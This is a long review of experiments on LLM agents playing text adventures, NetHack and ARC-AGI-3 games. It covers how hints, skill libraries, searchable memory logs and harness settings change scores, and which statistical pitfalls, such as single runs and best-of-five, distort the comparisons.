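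The rest looks like poor execution. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then couldn't get back down, though they only had to reverse the directions they had taken up, which were still in the prompt. In *Zork I*, models misidentified where they had dropped a matchbook, giving the Studio instead of the Atlantis Room. A history limit like BALROG's 16 observations can't explain these errors, because the agents had the full game history. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025), a summary of the benchmark, also reports that every leading model had trouble in Zork's maze.

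How much a hint helps also depends on execution. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same without hints, at 22.8 and 23.2 per cent, but with hints Gemini scored 23 points more because it could make much better use of good information. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the same booklets and gained one point, probably because it got lost or stuck too early to use most of the advice, rather than because it already knew everything in them. The "half" that applies to GPT-5 is therefore not a general split between knowledge and execution in text adventures, since the effect of each depends on the other.

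General advice seems to help much less than specific hints. *Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 on *Zork I* for up to 500 moves. One prompt was minimal, and the other drew on the original manual to explain commands, combat, strategy and the trophy case. Neither the manual nor extended thinking made a visible difference. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved the best score, about 75 out of 350 points, and the average was below 10 per cent.

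The obvious explanation is that these models already know how to play a text adventure but lack the solution to the next puzzle. With five games for each model and prompt, though, the experiment is too small to rule out a modest benefit from the manual. Gerrits also gives a total of 40 games, although the six model configurations he lists would make 60. His agents couldn't restore a saved game, so one unlucky fight could end a run early whatever the prompt contained.

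Zork begins beside a mailbox with a leaflet in it. In Gerrits's transcripts, ChatGPT took the leaflet, left to explore, and several times came back to open the mailbox again. Gerrits attributes this to a lack of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, but he also considers a simpler possibility, that the model failed to find the earlier visit in a long transcript. Only Claude ever used the option of giving up when it was stuck.

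### How much a single game can mislead

The blog post *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures* (2025), on Entropic Thoughts, is a useful check on all these comparisons because it reports repeated runs of the same model on the same games. It starts with a simpler test in which seventeen models each played four adventures once, with a limited number of turns. A script counted achievements that the models had not been told about. In *9:05*, which follows an office worker's morning, the models had 40 turns to earn achievements such as answering the phone, showering and unlocking the car.

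He then had Gemini 2.5 Flash play seven adventures six times each:

| Game | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost Pig | 40 | 46 | 3 |
| Plundered Hearts | 19 | 28 | 4 |
| For a Change | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Dreamhold | 26 | 53 | 10 |
| Lockout | 23 | 46 | 11 |
| 9:05 | 53 | 86 | 14 |
| So Far | 0 | 71 | 32 |

Gemini's six scores in *9:05* ranged from 53 to 86 per cent. In the earlier comparison, 12 of the 17 models scored within that range, from GPT-4o to Grok 4, so one playthrough of *9:05* isn't enough to rank them. Scores varied much less in games with a fairly linear opening, such as *Lost Pig*, than in games with many distractions.

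Luck also affected the post's ranking. Before these repeat games, he had compared five of the best models on three more adventures. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28 per cent in *For a Change* and 33 per cent in *Plundered Hearts*, which helped put it level with models that cost many times more. Each score was higher than any of Flash's six later results in the same game.

TextQuests is less exposed to this problem because it averages over 25 games, but each model played each game only once with hints and once without. If the typical spread is about 15 points a game, as in the seven adventures above, an average over 25 games has a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 4. Luck could easily explain GPT-5's unaided lead of 3.9 points over Claude Opus 4.1, but not the 32 points GPT-5 gained from the hints. These estimates are rough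 because the blog's achievements cover the openings of the games, and luck may matter more or less over 500 steps.

The same blog post concludes that hints help models "surprisingly little", while leading questions that keep them on track help a lot. The remark about hints is the author's impression from earlier sessions, in which the models hardly used the hints they had, and he didn't compare scores with and without them. TextQuests measured the effect of hints over 25 games and found a large one for strong models, but the weaker models in its table fit his remark quite well. The benefit of leading questions is also plausible, since asking an agent what it is currently trying to achieve does some of the planning for it.

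### Could the models have memorised the games?

A model that had memorized a published solution could finish one of Infocom's games without planning, and its score would measure recall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned Zork many times, and Cui and colleagues strongly suspect that this model and others were trained on transcripts of people playing the game.

If the models saw walkthroughs in training, they made poor use of them. Following a walkthrough earns about 29 per cent of the points in *Zork I* in the first 100 moves, and the best agents in the TALES paper got less than half of that. Cui and colleagues compared this with a game they call Simon Says with Memory, in which the prompt lists all the correct commands and the agent enters them in order. One wrong command sends the agent back to the start. Nearly all the strongest models came close to a perfect score on the hardest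 version, which takes 100 steps. Since they could follow a long solution when given one, they probably didn't have a solution to Zork in a form they could use. The comparison isn't perfect, because fights in Zork depend partly on chance, so a fixed list of commands can fail.

Cui and colleagues treat Simon Says as a basic requirement for text adventures, since scores on it correlate strongly with scores on TALES (r = 0.83). Better models tend to do better on both, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one ability depends on the other. OpenAI's o1 is a counterexample, since it did badly on the hardest Simon Says but scored 97.8 per cent on TextWorld and 10.3 on Jericho, higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both.

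In TextQuests, putting the InvisiClues hint booklets in the prompt nearly doubled GPT-5's score. Fans have long kept these booklets online, so the models had probably seen at least some of them in training. If GPT-5 had been able to recall the hints when it needed them, adding them to the prompt would have helped little.

Partial recall is harder to exclude. Writers describe the opening of *Zork* far more often than its later puzzles, so a model could earn its first points from memory and then run out of remembered solutions. In a possible example from Gerrits, Claude Opus 4.5 noted on entering the maze that the maze in *Zork I* has a specific solution, but then proposed dropping items to mark its path or trying the exits systematically. It seems to have known that a solution existed but not what it was.

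Dropping items in the maze helps a player tell whether a room is new. The rooms have identical descriptions, and going back the way you came doesn't always return you to the same room, so the chat history alone doesn't show this. Players have used dropped items as markers since the game came out. Gerrits wrongly considers the practice pointless because the chat history already records every move. In one game, Claude's error was to use its lantern as a marker and later walk into the dark without it.

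Models do much better on generated games, which no model could have memorised, than on published ones. But the generated games are also shorter and easier, so the comparison doesn't show how much memorisation contributes. A fairer test would keep Zork's puzzles, change its map, names and objects, and see whether scores fell. Neither Phan and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues tried this.

One blogger, derekjames, got around the problem by writing a new game with ten rooms and three keys. In its main puzzle, the player has to find a crank's missing handle elsewhere, then turn the crank to rotate the room next door. *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* (June 2026) reported that models rarely turned the crank and then walked around to see what had changed. When they did come across a change, they had great difficulty connecting it with the crank. They also tended to expect a new doorway out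 of the room they were in, rather than one into the room they wanted to reach.

Later that summer, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 solved the game for the first time, as he announced in *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* (2026). Every earlier model he tried had failed, and no published walkthrough could have helped this one. One win in one small game, with his own harness, is thin evidence about Opus 5 in general, but it does show that an agent can now solve this kind of puzzle without having read the answer.

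## Experiments that change the actions an agent can choose

In a text adventure, typing "north" takes the player into the next room. In NetHack, the same trip can take dozens of commands, because the player has to cross the room, find the door, follow the corridor and deal with whatever is in it. An agent that makes little progress may be unable to plan, or it may only be bad at moving around. Researchers can test this by giving the agent larger actions, each of which combines many commands.

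In September 2026, Cupiał and colleagues changed the actions an agent can choose in NetHack with CodeHack, a library of Python procedures they call skills. One skill explores the current level, another fights a nearby monster and another puts on a helmet. By contrast, a primitive action is a single game command, such as one step east.

### Primitives, skills or both

Fourteen models played NetHack under three conditions. They could choose only primitive actions in the first, only from 78 skills in the second, and from both in the third, which Cupiał and colleagues call mixed control.

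Everything else stayed the same, including the game settings, the observation format, the prompt template and the software that carries out the actions. This isolates the effect of the change much better than comparing two leaderboard entries would.

The shared software also keeps a map of what the hero has seen, and every agent gets a text summary of it, so the skill agents' advantage can't come simply from having a map. But skills make more use of the map because they run a route-finding program over exact positions, while a model using primitives has to work out each step from the text.

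If the model chooses "explore", the software starts that procedure, which takes a step, updates the map and decides on the next step. After every step, the software checks whether the hero has lost health or a hostile monster has come within reach. If a jackal runs in through a door, the skill stops and the model gets a new observation, after which it might choose "fight_melee". If nothing interrupts the skill, it continues until it has finished or can't go on. If a skill takes no steps at all, the software sends the model a message so that it can try something else.

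Researchers in reinforcement learning call this kind of procedure an option. An option ω has three parts, each depending on h, the history of the game so far:

- I(ω), the set of histories in which the agent may start it
- π(a | h), the probability that it takes primitive action a
- β(h), the probability that it stops

In CodeHack, the agent may start any skill at any time, so the initiation set I(ω) contains every history. A skill ends, with β(h) = 1, when it has finished its task or something unexpected has happened. The language model chooses which skill to start, but not its individual steps.

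### Results in NetHack

These are the averages for the 14 models:

| Measure | Primitives | Both | Skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progression score (%) | 0.69 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Tokens per game (millions) | 6.72 | 3.54 | 1.74 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

Skills nearly tripled progression and cut model calls per game to about a fifth. The average costs mostly reflect GPT-5, which was far more expensive than the other models. For the other models, the average still fell from about $0.80 a game with primitives to $0.14 with skills, a saving of more than 80 per cent.

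GPT-5 gained the most from skills. Its progression score rose from 1.78 to 4.64, and it reached dungeon level 4 in 84 per cent of games, up from 3 per cent. It reached level 8 in a quarter of its games with skills and in none without them.

The choice of model also mattered much more with skills. All 14 models had an average depth between 1.00 and 1.59 with primitives, but with skills the averages ranged from 1.19 for Google's small Gemma 3 4B to 5.73 for GPT-5. The primitive interface kept every model near the entrance, so its results couldn't show which model planned best.

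Mixed control did almost as well as skills alone on average, but its effect depended on the model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored slightly higher with both kinds of action (3.17) than with skills alone (2.88). Gemma 3 12B's score fell from 0.89 with skills alone to 0.13 with both. The longer list of actions probably made choosing harder for the weaker model, which had to select a kind of action as well as what to do.

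Primitives are useful when the library lacks a needed skill. In one game, a guard in a vault told GPT-5's hero to drop the gold, but CodeHack has no skill for that. After opening and cancelling several unrelated menus, GPT-5 used primitives to drop all 650 pieces and walk out along the corridor, then went back to "explore". Cupiał and colleagues chose this example to show that such recoveries are possible, and don't report how often they happen.

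### What the skills add besides a shorter horizon

Skills shorten the series of actions a language model must choose, but they also supply knowledge of the game and do much of the local planning. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the shorter series, or how much language models struggle with long ones.

GPT-5 played seven MiniHack tasks, and skills raised its success rate by an average of 55 percentage points. In a task where the hero must find a wand of death and use it on a minotaur, its success rate rose from 28 to 97 per cent. In the hardest quest, it rose from zero to 25 per cent.

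Each quest includes a river of lava, which BALROG's agents failed to freeze with a wand of cold. For MiniHack, Cupiał and colleagues added seven skills to the library, with names such as "freeze_lava_wand" and "levitate_over_lava_river". The names show how to cross the lava and the code carries out the steps, so GPT-5 no longer had to work out what an item was for. It still had to pick up a suitable item and use it at the right time.

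Three of the other MiniHack tasks are a better test because they contain no such puzzle. The hero only has to find the staircase in a level of three, five or ten rooms. With skills, GPT-5 succeeded almost every time. The tasks require little besides exploration, so its earlier failures must have come from exploring badly.

The main library also contains hints, such as "goto_choke_point", which points the model to fighting where few monsters can reach it, and "dip_for_excalibur", which refers to getting Excalibur by dipping an ordinary sword in a fountain. The prompt briefly describes every skill. Cupiał and colleagues didn't include a simple control in which the primitive-only agents get those descriptions as advice, without the code. If their scores rose, part of the advantage would come from knowledge.

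Researchers can also simplify the commands without adding any advice. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, an ICLR blog post, describes tests of this on agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. The modified interface lists the items and lets the agent pick one by number instead of by inventory letter. In small test rooms, the agents learned to choose the right gem from a menu or from their inventory. In the full game, these changes brought only a modest improvement, even when combined with changes to how the agents saw text and their own character. Clumsy commands are evidently an obstacle, but removing them didn't help these agents reach much more of the dungeon. Language agents may differ, because they already read their inventory as text.

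In another experiment, Cupiał and colleagues removed one family of skills at a time and had Gemma 4 31B play 64 games with each reduced library. Removing the exploration skills hurt performance the most. This is unsurprising for an agent limited to skills, because the exploration skills include the command for taking the stairs down, and without it the hero can hardly leave the level.

The result for mixed control is more informative because those agents could still walk and take the stairs with primitives, yet losing the exploration skills also hurt them more than losing any other family. A large part of the skills' benefit therefore comes from exploring a level and finding the way down. That takes some planning, but only over one floor of the dungeon. Getting the equipment needed for Medusa requires planning much further ahead, and most of these games ended long before that problem could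 arise.

### Training with skills and with primitives

Cupiał and colleagues also trained two small models on NetHack by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for points in the game. Both models had to name an action at once, without writing out any reasoning. The table compares them before and after training:

| Model and actions | Progression before (%) | Progression after (%) | Depth before | Depth after |
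| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, primitives | 0.12 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 0.90 | 3.37 | 1.48 | 4.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, skills | 1.59 | 3.45 | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, primitives | 0.29 | 1.94 | 1.17 | 1.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, both | 0.94 | 3.64 | 1.81 | 4.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, skills | 1.49 | 4.36 | 2.45 | 5.51 |

The paper's headline result is that the average gain in depth was 7.2 times as large with skills as with primitives. The gain in progression was only about 1.5 times as large. The two ratios differ because the primitive-only agents improved without going down. Their average depth stayed near 1.5, so most of their progression must have come from experience levels. They learned to fight near the entrance, which earned them points in the game.

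Every agent in the comparison received 264 training updates, but the amount of play differed. Each update used 16 decisions from each of 32 stretches of play per graphics processor, for a total of about 135,000 decisions per processor over the whole run. With primitives, each decision is one command, but a skill can carry out dozens of commands, so the skill agents saw much more of the dungeon.

Whether this comparison is fair depends on the question. Someone with a fixed computing budget cares about the compute needed to run and train the model, and the skill agents also learned faster in wall-clock time. Testing whether skills let a model learn more from the same experience would require an equal number of game steps, so the primitive-only agents would have to train for longer.

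Qwen 3.5 4B reached 4.36 after training with skills. GPT-5, a far larger model that reasons before it acts, reached a similar 4.64 without this training. When the researchers had Qwen imitate 1,024 games by Gemma 4 31B before the skills training, it reached 5.25.

After training, Llama mostly used a few skills, mainly exploring, taking the stairs down, fighting, opening doors and searching for hidden ones. An agent can get from the first level to the fifth by repeating these, while the code handles navigation and attacks. A score of 4 or 5 is therefore weak evidence of long-term planning, whichever model achieves it.

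### NetPlay and the seven rules

Replacing a model with a script that uses the same skills also shows what the model contributes. In *Playing NetHack with LLMs*, Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues (2024) did this with NetPlay, an early agent that ran on GPT-4 Turbo. NetPlay's model had trouble finding its way around a level, so they gave it a skill called "explore_level", which used a search method from AutoAscend, a hand-coded NetHack bot.

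They then wrote a script of seven rules, checked in order. It closes any open menu, fights nearby enemies, heals or prays when health is below 60 per cent, eats when hungry, picks up food and potions, goes down when nothing is left to explore, and otherwise explores and tries kicking doors open. All the agents played as Valkyries:

| Agent | Games | Average points | Average depth | Average game turns |
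| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NetPlay | 20 | 285 | 2.60 | 1,292 |
| NetPlay with written advice | 10 | 405 | 2.00 | 2,627 |
| Seven rules | 100 | 250 | 2.35 | 1,306 |
| AutoAscend | 100 | 11,342 | 4.01 | 21,170 |

GPT-4's lead over the seven rules could easily be due to chance, so with these skills the model's decisions added nothing measurable in the full game. The result and the model are old, but the comparison is valuable, and the CodeHack study has no equivalent. Running a script that explores, fights and descends using CodeHack's skills would show how much of GPT-5's 4.64 came from the model's decisions rather than from the skills.

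Some of NetPlay's failures had little to do with strategy. NetHack shows a confirmation prompt before the hero attacks a peaceful creature. When a shopkeeper blocked the way, the model would answer no, try to walk past again and trigger the same prompt, until the run timed out.

Skills can also lead a model to overlook a simple solution. In one of the small tests by Jeurissen and colleagues, a boulder blocked a corridor and the agent, which used GPT-4, started with either a pickaxe or wands that could remove it. When it had only wands, it kept calling the general exploration command "explore_level" and ignored the boulder, and it succeeded in one game out of five. It succeeded in three when it was told to remove any boulder in its way, and in all five when it was told which tools to use and how.

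The written advice in the second row of the table included staying on the first two levels until the hero was stronger, much as AutoAscend does. With this advice, the agent lived about twice as long and gained more experience, but several of its heroes starved because they couldn't find enough corpses to eat on those levels.

### How far hand-written rules go

AutoAscend, a hand-coded bot, won the 2021 NetHack Challenge, which was open to programs of any kind. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that 483 entrants registered and that hand-coded bots took the first three places. AutoAscend's median score was 5,300 points, nearly three times that of the best bot built around a neural network.

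The agent's programmers wrote a set of strategies that can interrupt one another. The agent stops exploring to fight when a monster appears, and stops fighting to heal in an emergency. Its food policy has three rules: it eats fresh, safe corpses until full, eats stored rations when hungry, and prays when fainting if it hasn't prayed in the last 500 turns. The programmers did the planning when they wrote these rules, though an observer who saw only the game might attribute it to the agent.

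*Dungeons and Data* (2022), which introduced a large collection of recorded NetHack games, places the bot's median score in the top 15 per cent of human players who had ever got past the beginner stage. About one in 20 of its Valkyries passed 30,000 points, and a similar share reached dungeon level 10 or experience level 10. But Hambro and colleagues stress that no entrant came close to winning. *LuckyMera* (2023), which presents a toolkit for building NetHack agents, reports that an older bot, BotHack, did win the game, but mostly by using an exploit that no longer works.

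The competition ranked bots by the game's own points, which encouraged some of them to stay on the upper levels. This protected weak characters from dangerous monsters but probably also contributed to the large number that starved.

### What GPT-5's remaining failures show

With skills, GPT-5 no longer had to navigate each room itself, but it still scored only 4.64. Whatever still limited its score was not necessarily a lack of planning.

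Other causes remain, including gaps in CodeHack, such as the missing skill for dropping gold, and the limit of 5,000 steps per game, which was far too short for a win. Cupiał and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures involve fine control in fights, rare game knowledge, managing supplies and strategic planning, but they don't say how many games each of these ended. Counting deaths from starvation or avoidable fights would help separate them.

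GPT-5 with skills got deeper on average than AutoAscend playing the same kind of character (5.73 against 4.01), but it earned only about 1,280 points to AutoAscend's 11,342. AutoAscend stays on the first level until its hero reaches experience level 8. GPT-5 seems to have gone down without much preparation, although it had the skills to stay, fight and collect armour first. If so, it failed at the kind of planning the game is supposed to test. The evidence is indirect, however, because the two sets of games came from different experiments and AutoAscend's games lasted much longer.

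Kenny (2026) introduced the Glyphbox harness in "It's 2026. Can LLMs Play NetHack Yet?", a post on *Vaguely Aligned*. Glyphbox gives the model navigation commands, hides old observations and lets it keep notes. Its best score of 12.56 is far above GPT-5's average with CodeHack, but it is hard to credit skills for the difference because that score was the best of many games by a newer model, which also had help with its memory.

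A better test of the horizon itself would let the model choose several primitive actions at a time. Fox and colleagues let their agents send up to 30 commands in one reply. This cuts the number of replies without giving the model an expert's exploration program, because the model still chooses every command. Comparing batches of one, five and 30 commands, with everything else unchanged, would show whether fewer replies help on their own.

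The newest models may need the skills less. GPT-6 Astra's best leaderboard game scored more than four times GPT-5's average with CodeHack. The CodeHack study tested no model stronger than GPT-5, so it isn't known whether the skills would still triple the score of a model like Astra.

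## Experiments that change what an agent can remember

BALROG's window of 16 observations covers about 0.16 per cent of a NetHack game of 10,000 actions. Prayer can save a dying hero, but only if enough time has passed since the last prayer, and a prayer made 300 turns ago no longer appears in the prompt.

The window hurts the agent less than one might expect from that percentage, because every NetHack observation includes the inventory, the hero's condition and a map of the explored part of the current level. The agent loses information that is no longer on the screen, such as the way to the stairs on another level or its reason for going back up.

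A longer prompt would help, and some models now accept a million tokens. But long prompts are expensive, and Fox and colleagues cite evidence that models use information less reliably as a prompt grows. They therefore distinguish accessed information, which is in the model's context at that moment, from accessible information, which the agent can look up with a tool. In their experiments, accessed information is at most about a million tokens, while accessible information can exceed ten million.

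### A log that the agent can search

The PRO-LONG harness saves everything and leaves the agent to find what it needs. The model runs inside a coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex, which lets it read files and run programs. After each action, the harness adds an entry to a text file with the action, the resulting screen and the agent's own summary of its plan, and it never shortens or deletes entries.

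On each turn, the current observation is at the end of the file. The model can search the earlier entries for a word or write a short Python program to go through them. For example, to decide whether to pray, it could find the last prayer in the file and work out how many turns ago it was.

The model then submits its batch of commands. The harness stops the batch early and returns control to the model if the hero takes damage or changes level, a new monster appears, or one command uses several game turns.

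Fox and colleagues compared this with an agent that had the same model and tools but no log. The agent without the log gets the current observation in its prompt, can see earlier ones until its context of about 250,000 tokens fills up, and can write notes to files. This makes it a much stronger baseline than BALROG's agent.

### Five games with one memory

Each agent played NetHack in "lifetimes" of five episodes. An episode could last up to 20,000 actions, four times the limit in the CodeHack study. When the hero died, the agent started again, and the PRO-LONG agent kept its log of the earlier games.

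Fox and colleagues took the best progression score from each lifetime and averaged these over all the lifetimes:

| Model and coding agent | Lifetimes in each condition | Average best of five, with log (%) | Average best of five, no log (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6, Codex | 10 | 24.5 | 13.5 |
| Kimi K3, Mini-SWE | 15 | 11.3 | 5.1 |

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Mini-SWE is a coding agent with about 200 lines of code and a single tool.

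In the first episode, the log made only a modest difference, and all the agents were weak, including BALROG's own agent running on the same models. So most games of NetHack probably don't end because of poor memory within the game. Many decisions that keep a hero alive depend on what is on the screen. In one PRO-LONG game, a troll had reduced the hero to 11 of 40 hit points, and the agent zapped the troll with a wand of polymorph, which changes a monster into a different one. The map showed the troll and the inventory listed the wand, so the agent didn't need the log to think of this.

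The log's advantage appeared in the later episodes. The agents may have learned from their earlier deaths, but there are two other possible explanations.

### Why the best of five goes up without learning

The best of several scores tends to be higher than a single score, even if the player learns nothing. If an agent has a probability p of an exceptional game each time it plays, its chance of at least one in k games is:

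1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an agent never improves, and scores 20 in one game out of ten and 2 in the rest. Its average score is 3.8. Over five games, it has a 41 per cent chance of scoring 20 at least once, so its best score averages 9.4. On a graph of the best score so far, the rise from 3.8 to 9.4 would look like learning.

This also happens with real agents. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.5 play every game five times with PRO-LONG and wiped its memory between runs. Its average score was 41.2 per cent on a single run and 60.1 per cent when they counted only its best run in each game.

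A best-of-five score is therefore only comparable with another best-of-five score. The 24.5 and 13.5 in the table are comparable with each other, but GPT-5.6's 24.5 is not comparable with GPT-6 Astra's best leaderboard game of 20.61. The 24.5 is an average over ten lifetimes with memory carried over, while the 20.61 is the best of five separate games.

Even at equal k, the gap between two agents can grow from episode to episode without either of them learning. Suppose a second imaginary agent has its exceptional game one time in 20 instead of one in ten. On average, its best score trails the first agent's by 0.9 points after one game and by 3.3 after five, although neither learns. On ARC-AGI-3, the gap between the agents with and without a log also widened as Fox and colleagues counted more runs, even though no memory passed between runs.

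The order of the scores is better evidence. Several PRO-LONG lifetimes scored below 5 per cent in their first one or two episodes and later reached 20 to 40 per cent, while the agents without a log mostly kept scoring low. With Kimi, the best score in any lifetime was 12.6 per cent in the first three episodes and 37.9 per cent in the last two. This rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the best of Kimi's 75 games would have a 40 per cent chance of falling in episode four or five even if order made no difference.

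Averaging the scores from all the first episodes, all the second episodes and so on would show whether scores rise from one episode to the next. Fox and colleagues plot every episode separately but report only the best score so far. They also don't say whether the notes written by the agent without a log survived the hero's death, so we can't tell whether the experiment compares a full record with the agent's own notes or with almost nothing.

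### What the fixed seed repeats

All five episodes of a lifetime use the same random seed, and the agent receives a message saying so at each restart. The log may therefore contain solutions to parts of the next game.

The seed fixes whatever NetHack generates before the first command, including the layout of the first level and the meaning of item labels, which the game shuffles at the start. If a murky potion healed the hero in the first episode, murky potions should also heal in a second episode with the same seed, and an agent with a log can look this up.

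Deeper levels are less certain to repeat. NetHack creates a level when the hero first arrives, using the same stream of random numbers as fights and other events. Unless the experimenter fixes the levels separately, a hero who fights differently on the first level will usually find a different second level. Fox and colleagues don't say whether they fixed the levels separately.

If the whole dungeon repeats, an agent can raise its score by searching the log for the route to each staircase and going straight down. This would be a good use of memory, but weaker evidence that the agent had become better at NetHack, because it would have learned one dungeon, much as Go-Explore learned one fixed Atari game.

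Keeping the log but changing the seed after every death would show whether the log helps only in the dungeon it describes. Any remaining gain would have to come from lessons that apply to other dungeons, such as not fighting a particular monster at close range.

### A game without a manual

NetHack agents also bring a lot of knowledge from training, so they need their memory less than a complete beginner would. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced games designed to remove that advantage. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo command and sometimes a mouse click. It gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make the games unlike existing ones.

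In one of the public games, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path. The player has to plan routes so that the ghosts hold switches open at the right moments. An agent that forgets what happened the last time it rewound has to relearn what rewinding does.

The scoring makes this forgetting expensive. If a good human player completed a level in h actions and the agent needed a, the score for that level is:

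level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115 per cent

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more in a game's score. Claude Opus 4.6 led the official leaderboard with 0.50 per cent when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

Later that year, Opus 4.6 scored 42.4 per cent with PRO-LONG. The official score came from private games and this one from public games, but the gap is far too large for that to be the main reason. The log accounts for only part of the gap. Fox and colleagues found that it added between 15.7 and 21.0 points for each of three models, so Opus 4.6 must have scored above 21 per cent with coding tools alone.

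They then varied the tools, using GPT-5.5 on the 25 public games with a limit of 500 actions each:

| What the agent had | Average score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| All tools, no log | 24.0 |
| Log, file reading only | 23.1 |
| Log, reading and text search | 27.2 |
| Log, reading, text search and Python | 38.3 |
| Log and all tools | 41.2 |

The agent needed both the tools and a complete record. A record it could only read was of little use, probably because the log of a single game could run to more than 300,000 lines, far too many for the model to read through.

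Python also helps with tasks unrelated to memory, such as finding objects on the board or calculating a route. Some of the 11 points it added therefore came from better computation, and the experiment can't separate those from the points due to better memory.

The log affected the agent's score more than its notes did. When Fox and colleagues deleted the agent's own files after every turn, its score barely changed with a log (41.2 to 40.7) but fell from 24.0 to 19.9 without one. Cutting the context to about a quarter of its usual size also didn't hurt the agent with a log, while the agent without one got steadily worse.

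The benefit of keeping a log varied greatly between games. The agents with and without a log both did well in two of the shorter games, where the current board shows most of what the player needs. In a maze where the player moves two blocks at once, the agent scored 100 per cent in all five runs with a log and averaged 34.2 per cent without one.

### One model, two harnesses

An agent can also lose its own earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, 2026) reports that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

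OpenAI changed both settings. Its harness kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises older material instead of deleting it, when the conversation grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI was defending its own model and recommending its own software, but the change is large enough to be hard to dismiss. The post doesn't give a score for each setting alone, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

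ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted settings of this kind in a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He considered general settings fair if any customer can use them and the tester reports them along with the cost, but he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark.

Some evidence supports his objection to purpose-built harnesses. For *ARC-AGI-3*, researchers developed harnesses on three of the public games and then tried them on the others. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game and left it at 0 in another. A harness may therefore contain its designers' solution to one type of puzzle.

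In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* published results for the same model in two general harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. These are the scores on the semi-private games, which the public can't see, at each setting for how much the model reasons:

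| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9, come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Astra scored higher with the adapter at the lowest effort setting than in the Standard harness at the highest.

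Astra evidently didn't need to think for long before each move if it could keep what it had already worked out. ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so the small differences within the adapter column mean little, and the odd dip at low effort in the Standard column may also be noise.

Astra must have left most games unfinished in the Standard harness, so the gap is not only due to wasted moves. It solved almost everything with the adapter, but ARC Prize counted only 167 combinations of game and effort setting that it solved in both harnesses, out of about 480 in the public and semi-private sets. Wasted moves could in theory have a large effect too, since an agent that finished every level but used 26 per cent more actions than the human baseline would score about 63.

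That failure could reflect poor planning or unfamiliar conditions. ARC Prize points out that the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, so a model that does badly has failed to write down what it would need later. Choosing what to write down is arguably part of planning. But OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so taking it away makes the task unfamiliar as well as harder.

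Both scores are useful if they are kept separate. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7. Astra still did far better than Sol on the same harness, but about 37 points of its 99.9 came from the change of harness.

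### Is searching a simulator planning?

In the maze with two blocks, the PRO-LONG agent looked up its old moves and also wrote a simulator, which its instructions did not require. The simulator predicted where both blocks would go after each key press, and the agent added new rules when later levels introduced switches. It then ran a breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of one move, then every sequence of two, and so on, skipping positions it has already reached. The search found routes of more than 50 actions.

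The log mattered here because the agent could use it to test its simulator. In another game, the agent replayed its recorded actions through the simulator, compared the predicted boards with the real ones and corrected a rule it had got wrong.

On one view, this avoids planning. Once the simulator is right, a few lines of standard code find the route, and the model doesn't have to foresee the result of any move. A high score then shows that the model can write programs, but not that it could keep a 50-step plan coherent without them, which is what many readers take a long-horizon score to mean.

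On the other view, planning means predicting what actions will do and choosing a sequence that leads to the goal, and the agent did both. It worked out the undisclosed rules, decided which facts about the board mattered, recognised the goal and noticed when its predictions failed. People use maps, diagrams and spreadsheets for the same purpose, and few would deny that a person who calculates a route has planned it.

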